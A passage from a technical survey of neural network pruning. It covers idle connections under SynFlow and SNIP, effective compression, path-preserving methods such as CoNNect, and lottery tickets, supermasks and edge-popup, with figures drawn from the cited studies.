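
When a round of SynFlow pruning cuts off some connections, their path scores drop to zero, so the next round removes them first. Because these removals count toward the pruning target, SynFlow removes fewer connections that still work.

Iterative SNIP also does this through its score, which multiplies a weight by the slope of the loss. The slope is zero for a connection that isn't on any path from input to output. Connections from a source with a nonzero bias would be an exception, but they don't normally arise because SNIP prunes before training, when biases usually start at zero.

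Repetition matters as much as the score. Ordinary SNIP uses the same formula but computes it only once, on the dense network, where every connection lies on many paths, so it cannot account for connections that its own cuts later disconnect. Vysogorets and Kempe call the removal of idle connections by the repeated methods fortuitous, since their designers did not intend it, and suggest that it may explain why these methods do well at high compression.

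### How the ranking of methods changes

Tanaka and colleagues compared SynFlow with SNIP and GraSP at equal direct compression and found that SynFlow did far better at extreme compression. Vysogorets and Kempe found the same on LeNet-300-100 when they plotted accuracy against direct compression, but SynFlow fell below SNIP and GraSP when they plotted the same networks against effective compression. At 100-fold direct compression, all of SynFlow's 2,662 connections work, while a SNIP mask of the same size has fewer working connections, so the original comparison matched a larger working network against smaller ones.

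Random pruning, SNIP and SynFlow performed about equally well on LeNet-300-100 at high effective compression, even though random pruning uses no information about the weights or the data. SynFlow's lead also shrank on the other networks, but much less on VGG-19 and ResNet-18.

Some of SynFlow's lead is real. It compressed VGG-16 by a factor of 100,000 and still did better than chance on CIFAR-10, whereas SNIP failed at a factor of 100 and GraSP at 1,000. SNIP fails on VGG networks because it removes whole layers, often before many idle connections have accumulated. That leaves no path through the network, so it fails whichever way its connections are counted.

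The gaps are smaller in convolutional networks partly because pruning must remove a whole kernel to disconnect two channels. Several methods also remove every connection in a layer of these networks at 99.9% sparsity or less, before a gap can develop. VGG-16 showed perhaps the smallest gap of any network tested.

### Circuits that lose their target

Pruning whole kernels, as Hamblin and colleagues did to isolate circuits in AlexNet, removes the protection that kernels provide. Each circuit is meant to reproduce the output of one target filter. To score a kernel, they multiplied its outputs by the slope of the target's response, averaged the absolute values over each image and summed these averages over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the highest-scoring kernels and did not retrain the network, because they wanted circuits that already existed in it.

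The disconnection figures come from a version of AlexNet that they had trained further with a penalty pushing kernels towards zero. This lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. They tested 13 densities, from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels that could affect the target, and circuits lost every path from the image to the target only at the lowest three:

| Share of relevant kernels kept | Probability that no path remains |
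|---|---|
| .01 | .057 |
| .005 | .298 |
| .001 | .807 |

At a density of .001, four in five "circuits" computed nothing about the image. Hamblin and colleagues scored these zero for how well they matched the target. The method can still succeed at that density, since their 13-kernel circuit kept only about one in a thousand of the relevant kernels.

Circuits that stayed connected could also contain dead ends, meaning kernels with no route back to the image or forward to the target. Hamblin and colleagues say that removing these kernels gives a smaller circuit that works in exactly the same way. That holds only if the constants from source filters keep their effect, and for their diagrams they deleted such filters along with their biases. In their measurements, this deletion affected the match with the target only when circuits kept less than 10% of the relevant kernels. The effect was usually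 small, and sometimes the match improved.

### Methods that keep paths open

Later researchers built connectivity into pruning directly. In 2023, Pham, Ta and colleagues, in *Towards Data-Agnostic Pruning At Initialization*, argued that a good mask needs both many paths and many working neurons. SynFlow preserves paths but squeezes them through few neurons, whereas random pruning keeps many neurons and few paths. Their method, node-path balancing, works through the network layer by layer and chooses the mask that maximises

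αN + (1 − α)P + βR,

where N is the number of working neurons, P is the number of paths, and R rewards spreading the weights over many kernels. The method scales N and P by their largest possible values, and the main experiments set α to 0.01 and β to 1.

Pham and colleagues tested node-path balancing on ResNet-20, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 at four sparsities from 68% to 99%. It beat PHEW, the strongest earlier method for pruning before training, in 11 of 12 settings, but by at most about one percentage point. The gains over methods that ignore paths were much larger. On ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, accuracy with random pruning fell from 84.65% at 90% sparsity to 35.99% at 99%. At 99% sparsity, node-path balancing reached 70.70% and SynFlow 66.05%. SynFlow leaves almost no idle connections, so its lower accuracy supports the argument that the arrangement of working connections matters as well as their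 number.

*CoNNect* (Franssen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the training that comes before pruning. It divides each absolute weight by the sum of absolute weights in its layer, multiplies these shares along every path, and adds the products to get a number φ between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of −log φ. This penalty grows without limit as the last path weakens, and it falls as the network concentrates its weight on a few strong paths.

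A test of CoNNect used a network with six inputs, of which only two mattered, and three hidden layers of five neurons. After training, 96% of the weights in each layer were pruned and the network was briefly retrained. Accuracy was about 50% if neither useful input still had a path to the output, about 75% if one did, and over 95% if both did. Across 100 random starts, CoNNect improved the results of both magnitude pruning and SynFlow pruning. With CoNNect, magnitude pruning did as well as SynFlow, because training had already made the useful paths strong.

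On larger networks, Franssen and colleagues added φ to existing methods that remove whole structures:

| Network and target | Existing method | With CoNNect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, 2.5 times less computation | 93.17% | 93.63% |
| ResNet-56, 16 times less | 80.24% | 83.12% |
| VGG-19, 8 times less | 65.89% | 69.38% |
| VGG-19, 16 times less | 57.48% | 62.56% |
| LLaMA-7B (a language model), 40% of weights removed | 46.66% | 47.91% |

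The language-model figures are averages over seven tests before any further training. The unpruned model scored 61.02%. At 40% removal, few connections are likely to lose all their paths, so the small gain probably comes from path strength being a better guide to importance rather than from keeping connections from being cut off.

Pasande and colleagues tested more directly whether idle connections reduce accuracy. They used dynamic sparse training, which keeps the number of connections fixed but regularly removes some and grows others. The standard version removes the smallest weights and regrows connections at random. Their guided version removes idle connections first and, 99% of the time, regrows connections that complete a path. On fully connected networks with four layers of weights, trained on CIFAR-100, the two versions performed almost equally well at 99% sparsity. At 99.9%, only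 48% of the standard version's connections worked, compared with more than 98% of the guided version's. The correct class was among the top five guesses for 20.90% of images with the standard version and 35.27% with the guided version.

### Where the correction matters

At the sparsities where pruned networks still match full ones, the correction is usually tiny.

Vysogorets and Kempe say the difference between the working and raw counts could be negligible for compression between 10-fold and 100-fold. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* supports this with an indirect check. If a mask contained many idle connections, shuffling the unpruned connections within each layer should reconnect some of the idle ones. At the highest sparsities that preserved full accuracy, shuffling changed the number of working connections by at most 0.26%.

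Random pruning of LeNet-300-100 is the exception, with a tenfold gap at 100-fold compression. When every layer loses the same share of connections, the formula used above predicts that 96% of surviving connections work at 90% sparsity, 82% at 95%, 30% at 98% and under 10% at 99%. Ideal gas quotas delay the drop, keeping about 98% of survivors working at 99% sparsity but fewer than one in five at 99.9%. Pasande and colleagues found a similar pattern in their wider networks. With layer rates that prune small layers less, nearly all connections in a random mask worked until a sharp drop at about 99.6–99.7% sparsity. With equal rates, the decline was earlier and more gradual.

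The same formula suggests that the raw count needs little correction for Frankle and Carbin's smallest LeNet ticket, which keeps 3.6% of the weights. Because they pruned a smaller share of the output layer, about 95% of the remaining weights would work if their positions within each layer were random. This is only a rough estimate, since magnitude pruning doesn't remove weights at random.

When individual weights are pruned, the raw count is a good enough estimate of the working count up to about 90% sparsity. Between 90% and 99%, it can be misleading if the network is fully connected and has a small layer that was pruned as heavily as the rest. Above 99%, the raw count is reliable only if the pruning method repeatedly removes idle connections. Convolutional networks can often be pruned further before the two counts differ.

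These thresholds don't carry over to structured pruning. For example, zeroing the ten outgoing weights of a neuron in LeNet-300-100's second hidden layer leaves its 300 incoming weights with no effect on the output, at any sparsity. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) notes that structured methods set to prune 20% per round remove more than that, and compare better with unstructured methods once the count includes the disconnected weights.

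## What a trained network uses and what the task needs

Even an exact count of working connections describes only one mask on one trained network. A wider network, another optimiser or a more gradual pruning method can give a very different count for the same task. Before drawing conclusions about the task, one has to distinguish three numbers that people often group together as what a network "needs".

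### Used, reachable and needed

The number of connections a trained network uses is the size of the smallest mask that keeps its accuracy at or above a chosen level, with the weights left as training set them. The reachable number is what a particular pruning method gets down to when it can also retrain the survivors. The needed number is the smallest possible with any mask and any weights, as long as the design of the network stays the same. If |m| is the number of ones in the mask and a is the accuracy demanded,

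used = smallest |m| with accuracy(m ⊙ θ) ≥ a, where θ are the trained weights
needed = smallest |m| with accuracy(m ⊙ θ) ≥ a, where θ can be any weights

The reachable number has no such formula because it depends on the procedure. The reachable and used numbers can't be smaller than the needed number, because each comes from a network that performs the task.

The network described earlier computes XOR with six weights, the minimum for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Switching on x₂ must raise the output when x₁ is off and lower it when x₁ is on. A single hidden neuron can push the output in only one direction as x₂ rises, so at least two neurons must receive x₂. For the same reason, at least two must receive x₁. The network therefore needs at least four incoming weights, plus an outgoing weight for each of at least two neurons, which makes six.

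The answer changes with the design. If inputs can also connect directly to the output, five weights are enough:

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The number of weights needed depends on the required accuracy as well as on the task and the network's design. If three right answers out of four are enough, the network needs only three weights, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is wrong only when both inputs are on.

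Most of Frankle and Carbin's ten-neuron XOR networks still solved the task after being pruned to two neurons and retrained, so in those cases pruning reached the number of neurons the task needs.

Nobody has a comparable proof for handwritten digits or photographs. Researchers can only measure how many connections a trained network uses or how far a method can prune it, and each result shows that the task needs no more connections than that.

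### Wider networks use more

Schoots and colleagues tested whether the number of weights a trained network uses depends on the network's size. Any solution that fits in a narrow network also fits in a wider one of the same design, with the extra weights set to zero. If training found the same solution at every width, the number of weights that survive pruning, which they call the core, would stay the same.

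For MNIST they scaled the hidden layers of LeNet-300-100 from 0.1 to 5 times their usual width and trained every network to the same loss. They then removed the smallest 2% of weights in each layer at a time, without retraining, until validation accuracy had fallen by 5%. They repeated this with ten random starts and five splits of the data. Multiplying their average surviving share by the size of each network gives the core:

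| Width | All weights | Share surviving | Core | Share expected if the core stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | about 17,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | about 64,000 | 91.0% |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | about 115,000 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | about 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | about 622,000 | 6.0% |

The core of the widest network is 37 times as large as the core of the narrowest, and larger than the whole double-width network before pruning. Yet the narrowest network's solution would fit in less than 1% of the widest network's weights.

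The CIFAR-10 experiments tested networks up to double width. A small residual network kept between 53% and 55% of its weights at every width, so its core grew almost exactly in proportion to the network. The share of weights kept also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes of the loss into weight changes. Convolutional networks of the default size kept 43.0% of their weights after training with Adam and 29.3% with Adagrad. In a network of 43.8 million weights, that is a difference of about six million.

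Schoots and colleagues call the surviving share "effective density", which is easy to mistake for the opposite of effective sparsity. It counts every unpruned weight, including any cut-off ones, which their procedure doesn't remove. The error is small here because they prune lightly. In the widest network, each neuron in the second hidden layer has ten outgoing weights and keeps 32.2% of them on average. If the survivors were at random positions, a neuron would lose all ten with probability 0.678¹⁰, or about 2%. Roughly 5,000 of the 622,000 surviving connections would then be cut off, and the share would be smaller still in the narrower networks.

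### Why the core grows

Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations for why the same share of weights is prunable at any width. The first was that weights that start small stay small. To test this, they compared the smallest 40% of weights before training with the smallest 40% after. If the two sets were unrelated, about 16% of all weights would be in both. In the first two layers of the widest MNIST networks, the overlap was only 3.1% and 4.6%, so the explanation fails there. In the convolutional networks trained with Adam, the overlap was above chance in every layer, so the starting weights may play a part.

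They also asked whether wider networks learn a different function that needs more weights. For each network, they listed the validation images it classified correctly, and they plotted the lists so that similar ones lay close together. The widest MNIST networks formed a cluster while the narrowest were scattered, which is consistent with wider networks learning a different function. The convolutional networks showed no pattern by width. This is weak evidence either way, because all the MNIST networks were over 90% accurate, so their lists could differ on only a small share of the images.

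The remaining idea was that a wide network spreads its work over more specialised neurons. The researchers did not test this directly and left it open. They relied on J. H. Park's 2022 measurements, in which doubling the width made neurons more selective with Adam and Adagrad but had mixed effects with plain stochastic gradient descent, the optimiser used for the MNIST networks.

A trained network may use more connections than its task needs because several neurons do the same job. Suppose ten hidden neurons each receive the input x with a weight of 1 and feed the output with a weight of 0.1, so that together they compute ReLU(x). Removing any one of them lowers the answer by a tenth, so the network uses all 20 connections if its output must stay within 5% of the original. But the task needs only two connections, since one neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 gives the same answer. Pruning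 without retraining can't find this solution because it never raises the remaining outgoing weight from 0.1 to 1.

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, studied this kind of spreading on a task of known size. They trained "student" networks of different widths to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. A student at least as wide as the teacher could copy it and leave its other weights at zero, so the number of weights needed stops growing at the teacher's width. They pruned the students by magnitude, by whole neurons and by a second-derivative estimate of damage like LeCun's. With all three methods, the number of remaining weights kept growing past the teacher's width.

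They compared this with a count of directions instead of weights. A direction is a combination of changes to many weights at once. To rank directions, they measured how far a student's outputs move when its weights shift slightly from their trained values θ*:

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ*)‖²

where the sum runs over n inputs. The second derivatives of L show which directions change the outputs most. Matveev and colleagues rebuilt each student from its top k directions and looked for the smallest k that brought the loss below a set level. Past the teacher's width, this number grew by only 1.7 for every added neuron, compared with 10.8 before it, although each neuron brings 21 parameters. (With very strict loss levels the change of pace was less clear.)

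In the ten-neuron example, small changes to the 20 weights affect the output for positive x only by changing the sum, over all ten neurons, of incoming weight times outgoing weight. Deleting weights one at a time doesn't reveal this. When Matveev and colleagues recomputed the output weights after pruning, much of the gap between the two counts closed, as one would expect if several neurons contributed to the same function.

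The direction count cannot replace a small circuit, though, because each direction involves every weight in the network, so describing one takes as many numbers as describing the network itself. The count also does not always level off. On MNIST, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, even though the wider networks were hardly more accurate. Matveev and colleagues read this as a sign that extra width still adds useful directions on MNIST.

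### Searching for the smallest network

Retraining removes the main handicap of these tests, but pruning methods still leave many more connections than the smallest networks have. In *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, Zhang and Papyan (2024) ran 485,838 experiments to measure this gap. Their task, the Cubist Spiral, is to separate two classes of points that lie along a spiral with straightened edges. The networks have two inputs, three hidden layers and one output, which is small enough that masks can be searched directly.

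The search has two phases:

1. Try every combination of 1 to 16 neurons in the three hidden layers, train each network, and keep the combination that reaches the target accuracy with the fewest parameters.
2. Within that combination, train networks with individual weights removed, and keep the one that reaches the target with the fewest parameters.

The second phase considers only masks in which every neuron has at least one connection on each side, so it never produces a source or a sink. It also skips masks that differ only in the order of the neurons. This left 25,992 masks for 95% accuracy and 266 million for 99.5%. Zhang and Papyan could try only 63,208 of the 266 million.

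They compared the results with nine pruning methods, including iterative magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow.

| Accuracy | Search | Best pruning method | Search from a better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 44 (iterative magnitude pruning) | 26 |
| 99.5% | 45 | 61 (gradual magnitude pruning) | 38 |

The 30-parameter network has 20 connections and 10 biases, and the 45-parameter network has 31 connections and 14 biases. Gradual magnitude pruning removes small weights in many steps during a single training run.

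Much of the advantage came from the first phase. For 95% accuracy, it ended with three neurons in each hidden layer, and a fully connected network of that shape has 37 parameters. For 99.5%, it ended with seven, three and three neurons, for 61 parameters. So a small, unpruned dense network beat every pruning method at 95% accuracy and tied with the best one at 99.5%.

Cut-off connections account for part of the shortfall. Zhang and Papyan drew the pruned networks and found pieces with no link to the input or the output. One network with 59 parameters had several such pieces and only 76.52% accuracy. Zhang and Papyan don't report how many connections work, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between 30 and 44 would disappear if one counted only those. Some pruned networks also kept weights so small that one could have removed them after training without lowering accuracy.

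Results were worse in wider networks, even though a wider network offers more masks to choose from. Almost every method failed at a width of 256, while results improved at a width of three. Zhang and Papyan proved a related result for random masks. If the network has at least four layers of weights and the number of surviving weights in each layer stays fixed, the probability that no path remains through the network approaches 1 as the width grows.

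The reason is that surviving connections in neighbouring layers rarely share a neuron when the layers are wide. Suppose 15 connections survive in each of two successive middle layers. The probability that a given connection in the first ends at the neuron where a given connection in the second begins is 1/width, so the expected number of such pairs is 15 × 15/width. That is about 14 at a width of 16, but less than one at a width of 256.

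Pruning almost always did worse than the search, even with the best width chosen in advance. Of 18,954 such runs, only two matched or beat the search: one with 29 parameters at 95.14% accuracy and one with 40 at 99.68%. These two runs also show that 30 and 45 parameters were not the true minimum.

Zhang and Papyan lowered the figures again by repeating the search from the random starting weights that had led to each winning network. The first phase now found that layers of three, two and two neurons were enough for 95% accuracy. The smallest network they found at this level has 26 parameters, the same number as a fully connected network of that shape, so nothing was pruned within its layers. The original search had tried this shape from other starting weights and had not reached 95%.

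That failure shows why trying masks can't establish what a task needs, even if every mask is tried. A mask that fails may be too small, or training may have failed to find the weights that would make it work. All the figures in the table, including those from the search, are therefore upper limits.

### Pruning a network with a known answer

Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, avoided this problem by building the small solution themselves. They designed a sparse network for a task, hid it among the random starting weights of a large one, and checked whether pruning methods could shrink the large network to the same size. A small network needs larger weights than a big one to produce equally large outputs, so they rescaled the planted weights to stop them from standing out.

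The experiments used three tasks. In ReLU, the network has to output max(x, 0) for a single input x. In Circle, it has to sort points in a plane into four classes by their distance from the centre. In Helix, it has to turn one number into the three coordinates of a point on a spiral curve. The smallest solution for ReLU is known to be a chain with one neuron per layer, which takes five weights in a network with five layers of weights.

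With a single round of pruning before training, every method failed when only 1% of the weights remained. Ten rounds of training and pruning worked much better on Circle, where SynFlow pruned the network to the size of the planted one. On ReLU and Helix, no method succeeded with fewer than about 10% of the weights.

A five-layer network with 100 neurons per hidden layer has about 30,000 weights for the ReLU task, so keeping 10% leaves about 3,000 connections for a function that needs five. The methods' limit may be lower, because Fischer and Burkholz tested no sizes between 1% and 10%, but even 1% would leave about 300 connections, 60 times as many as the function needs.

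The planted solution was present from the start in every case, so its absence can't explain the failures. Fischer and Burkholz conclude that the pruning algorithms are probably the limit. Their test is artificial, but accuracy dropped at similar sparsities when they and others pruned image networks.

### Different counts for the same task

Upper limits on the number of weights needed for MNIST vary widely. The cores in Schoots and colleagues' networks range from 17,000 to 622,000 weights, and Frankle and Carbin's smallest LeNet ticket has about 9,600. Zhao (2026) got down to about 1,097 in *Beyond Backpropagation*.

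Zhao's program trains networks without gradients. It changes a randomly chosen weight and keeps the change if the loss does not rise. The change can be setting the weight to zero, so the same procedure can train and prune. Zhao started with 334,336 weights in a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. After an initial phase of pruning alone, the program mixed pruning with other random changes, trying pruning first. With layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, the network was still more than 95.5% accurate with 0.33% of its weights, or less than one connection per neuron.

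Few of the 1,097 connections are likely to be idle. Unless an idle connection carries a constant from a source, removing it doesn't change the loss, so the program accepts the change whenever it tries removing the connection.

A version without layer normalisation kept about 4% of the weights, or 13,400, and had a test accuracy of 97.83%. The two versions differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the last two percentage points of accuracy can require more connections than all the other points together.

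When Zhao allowed only pruning, the share of weights left after five million trials was about a third at a width of 256, half at 512 and two thirds at 1,024. The program may have had less chance to remove weights from the wider networks, since five million trials amount to about 15 per weight in the narrowest network but fewer than two in the widest. The figures therefore don't show that the task needs more weights in a wider network.

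Starting with almost no connections and adding more until the network is good enough might avoid such problems. Yao and Dovrolis (2025) do this in *Growing Winning Subnetworks, Not Pruning Them*, with a method called PWMPR. It gives each missing connection the path score described earlier, leaving out the connection's own weight, which doesn't exist yet.

The method then picks new connections at random, favoring those with higher scores, and gives each a weight of zero. Always adding the highest-scoring connections instead concentrates the paths in a few neurons. Each round increases the number of connections by a quarter and is followed by a short period of training. Growth stops at the density where a curve fitted to the accuracies so far reaches 95% of its predicted ceiling.

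On CIFAR-10, the grown networks matched iterative pruning at a density of about 40%, whereas pruned networks stayed close to their best accuracy down to about 15%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 30% and 20%. Growing is useful in practice because it took about 1.5 times as much computation as training a dense network, compared with three to four times for iterative pruning. But it never removes connections that have become superfluous, and a different stopping rule would give a different density. The method therefore finds one achievable density, here higher than the one from pruning, although Yao and Dovrolis say that it discovers the density of a network.

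The connections that survive vary too. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, ran iterative pruning five times from each of five sets of starting weights. Runs from the same weights differed only in the randomness of training, such as the order of the images. Their masks overlapped barely more than random masks of the same size. The networks also gave different outputs, so they were not the same network with its neurons reordered.

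When Grosse and Backes held part of the randomness fixed, the overlap between masks rose above chance, even for networks trained on different datasets. Two masks can therefore share connections because their networks started from the same weights and went through similar random events. A shared pattern is evidence about the task only if it also appears in networks with unrelated starting weights.

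### Comparing tasks under the same conditions

Tasks may still be comparable if an experimenter fixes the width, starting procedure, pruning method and accuracy threshold. The excess may then be similar for each task, and the task with the larger count may really be the more demanding one. These controls are necessary. In the raw figures of Schoots and colleagues, the narrowest residual network has a core of about 15,000 weights for CIFAR-10 photographs, while the widest MNIST network has one of 622,000 for handwritten digits, but this doesn't mean that digits are 40 times harder.

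In several controlled comparisons, pruning does more damage on harder tasks, as one would expect. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), networks trained on the harder of two tasks lost accuracy much faster under magnitude pruning. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* reports a smaller difference in the same direction. Removing 99% of the weights made almost no difference to telling 0 from 1, but it lowered the score for telling 4 from 9 by on the order of 0.01. The paper infers that harder tasks need a larger essential subnetwork. However, both experiments measured the damage done by the same amount of pruning, which is related to the number of connections used but is not a direct count.

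Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, pruned by magnitude in much finer steps, 5,000 in all, with further training after each. They compared MNIST with KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format. Removing up to 98% of the connections caused little loss of accuracy. In a fully connected network, performance then collapsed when less than 1% of the connections remained for MNIST and about 1.2% for KMNIST. Performance on KMNIST, the harder set, also began to decline earlier and fell more gradually.

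When accuracy collapses suddenly, the count depends less on the threshold, because accuracy drops below 95% and 90% at almost the same number of connections. The threshold matters more for KMNIST, where accuracy declines gradually.

Pesce and colleagues liken the collapse to percolation, the point at which removing links breaks a network into separate pieces. Accuracy could collapse because the remaining paths are too few for the task, in which case we could learn something about digits and characters from the threshold. It could also collapse because pruning has cut most of the paths, in which case the threshold would mostly reflect the shape of the network and the pruning method. Counting the working connections at each step would help distinguish these explanations.

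The same doubt affects Pesce and colleagues' control experiment. They repeatedly swapped the ends of pairs of connections in a pruned network, which scrambles the wiring but leaves each neuron with the same number of connections. The scrambled networks could still learn, though not as well as the original, while equally sparse random networks could not learn at all. Pesce and colleagues conclude that the number of connections at each neuron matters for learning. But if every connection in a layered network works before the swaps, every connection still works afterwards, because no neuron loses its last incoming or outgoing connection. A random mask at this sparsity can leave most of its connections idle. The random networks may therefore have failed because they had too few working paths, regardless of the task.

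The broadest comparison comes from Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*. They used convolutional networks that process each image in up to five time steps, with up to six layers and 48 channels in each. During training they added a price for every resource to the loss:

total loss = task error + b × breadth cost + d × depth cost + t × time cost

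The multipliers b, d and t set the penalty for using each resource. After training, the researchers looked for the smallest set of layers and channels that kept 98% of the network's accuracy above chance, without retraining. With the same multipliers, networks used more resources for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, and still more for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Their other results show why no single number describes what a task needs. Shallow, wide networks could be about as accurate as deep, narrow ones, so a task that seems to need many layers under one set of penalties may need many channels under another. Higher penalties also reduced both resource use and accuracy.

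The 98% test also requires different levels of accuracy on different tasks. A network that scores 99% on MNIST, where guessing gives 10%, must keep about 97.2% accuracy to pass, while one that scores 40% on Tiny ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.5%, must keep only 39.2%. The Tiny ImageNet network may use more channels and still be much further from solving its task.

The planted networks show that the excess is not similar for every task. Fischer and Burkholz used the same methods, schedule and hidden-layer widths for ReLU and Circle. Circle needs more connections than ReLU because it has to combine two inputs and separate four classes. Yet SynFlow solved Circle with less than 1% of the weights and failed on ReLU at that density, so ranking the two tasks by the smallest number of connections that pruning reached would put them in the wrong order. This may be an unusually bad case, because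 ReLU is a regression task and Circle is a classification task. Tasks of the same type, such as two sets of characters, are safer to compare, especially if their order stays the same across several widths and pruning methods.

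## What a winning ticket preserves

We can learn little about a task from the number of connections that survive pruning, but we might learn more from their positions. But a winning ticket also includes its starting values, and its mask determines both how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. Any of these could explain why it trains well.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Researchers tell the explanations apart by changing one part of a ticket, training it again and comparing the accuracy. Suppose a layer has six weights that start at 0.4, −0.2, 0.7, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, and pruning keeps the first, third and fourth.

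| Version | Layer before retraining | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | 0.4, 0, 0.7, −0.5, 0, 0 | everything |
| New random values | −0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0 | the connections |
| Signs only | 0.42, 0, 0.42, −0.42, 0, 0 | the connections and their signs |
| Shuffled mask | 0, −0.2, 0.7, 0, 0, −0.3 | the number of connections in the layer |

If a winning ticket works as well with new random starting values, it doesn't depend on the original ones. If it works as well when only the signs of the original values are kept, their sizes don't matter. If it works as well when the mask is shuffled within each layer, only the number of weights kept in each layer matters, and the position of a single connection carries no information about the task.

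A drop in accuracy after shuffling is harder to interpret because either of two changes could have caused it. In the table, the shuffled version has different connections, but it also has the values −0.2 and −0.3 instead of 0.4 and −0.5.

### Signs and zeros

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested how much a ticket's starting values matter, using the same networks as Frankle and Carbin, LeNet-300-100 and three small convolutional networks. They kept each ticket's mask but either drew new values, shuffled the old values among the surviving connections, or gave all the surviving weights in a layer the same size, with a positive or negative sign. None of these versions trained as well as the ticket. All three improved when every weight kept its original sign, and the version with equal sizes and original signs did about as well as the ticket.

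This helps explain Frankle and Carbin's control, in which new starting values made tickets worse. New values drawn symmetrically around zero have the wrong sign about half the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training has difficulty moving a weight across zero, so a weight that starts with the wrong sign tends to keep it.

The initial signs also carry information about the trained network. A weight's values before and after training are correlated, and magnitude pruning keeps the weights that end up large. Most surviving weights therefore probably finish training with the sign they started with, so keeping their initial signs retains part of the trained solution.

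The zeros carry similar information. When Zhou and colleagues froze the pruned weights at their starting values instead of at zero, the networks usually did worse. They then set a pruned weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and froze the others at their starting values. The resulting networks did as well as ordinary tickets at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Zeroing the same number of pruned weights at random did worse, and so did zeroing those that had moved away from zero.

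Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is a kind of training, since on balance it moves the starting network towards the trained one. A weight that starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.02 falls below the pruning threshold, so the mask sets it to zero, the value it was approaching during training. A weight that grows from 0.30 to 0.80 is kept and reset to 0.30.

### Masks that work without training

If masking is a kind of training, a mask should improve an untrained network, and Zhou and colleagues found that it does. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance. With the mask from ordinary magnitude pruning, and the remaining weights still untrained, it got nearly 40% right. They called a mask that lifts an untrained network above chance a supermask.

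Two changes improved the result. The first was to keep only weights that ended up large and had the same sign before and after training. The second was to train the mask directly. Each weight received a number that set its probability of being kept, and gradient descent adjusted these probabilities while the weights stayed frozen. Enlarging the surviving weights in proportion to the number removed also helped.

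| Method | MNIST, fully connected network | CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Large weights with unchanged signs | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Same rule, with weights of equal size | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Trained mask | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Trained mask, equal sizes, enlarged | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary training of the weights | 97.7% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the approach to ImageNet. Their method, edge-popup, gives every connection a score and uses the highest-scoring k% of connections in each layer. Training changes only the scores. For a connection with weight w from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

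s ← s − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w,

where s is the score, α the learning rate, L the loss, I the total input to v, and Z the output of u. The product Z × w is what the connection adds to v's input. If adding it would lower the loss, the score rises. Connections outside the current mask receive updates too, so they can enter it later.

On ImageNet they kept 30% of the random weights in each layer:

| Network | Weights in use | Values of the weights | Accuracy |
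|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | trained | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | trained | 78.1% |
| Masked Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | random, in a bell curve | 67.95% |
| Masked Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | random signs, equal sizes within a layer | 73.3% |

The best masked network matched a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size, although none of its own weights had ever been trained.

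### Why a mask can build a solution

It is tempting to describe such a subnetwork as a solution hidden in the random weights, which the search merely uncovers. A small example shows why this description is misleading. Let a positive input x feed five hidden neurons with weights of 1, and let the random weights from those neurons to the output be 0.9, −0.4, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. Keeping the first, second and fifth gives

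y = (0.9 − 0.4 + 0.2)x = 0.7x,

while keeping the second and fourth gives

y = (−0.4 − 0.3)x = −0.7x.

The same weights can compute two opposite functions, depending on the mask, and the 32 possible masks give many others. The weights did not favour either of the two opposite functions before someone chose the mask.

The number of masks grows extremely quickly. There are 252 ways to keep five weights out of ten, and about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 out of 100. Ramanujan and colleagues use this to argue that a wide enough network must contain a good subnetwork. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny chance q of being good enough, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. (This treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights.)

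Two of their experiments fit the argument. On CIFAR-10, masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Widening the network while keeping the same number of weights also improved the result, so the gain came from having more masks to choose from.

Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 60 million bits. In these experiments, training adjusts only this choice, so everything the masked network learned about ImageNet is in its mask. *Slot Machines* (2021) shows something similar without removing connections. Its method picks one of several fixed random values for each connection, and with only two values per connection, LeNet-300-100 reached 97.0% on MNIST.

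Good performance from a mask doesn't show that the network already contained a mechanism for the task, because the search for the mask may have assembled one. The same concern applies to searches for small circuits inside trained networks. A flexible enough search could assemble a subnetwork that gives the right answers in a way the full network never uses.

### Shuffling masks made before training

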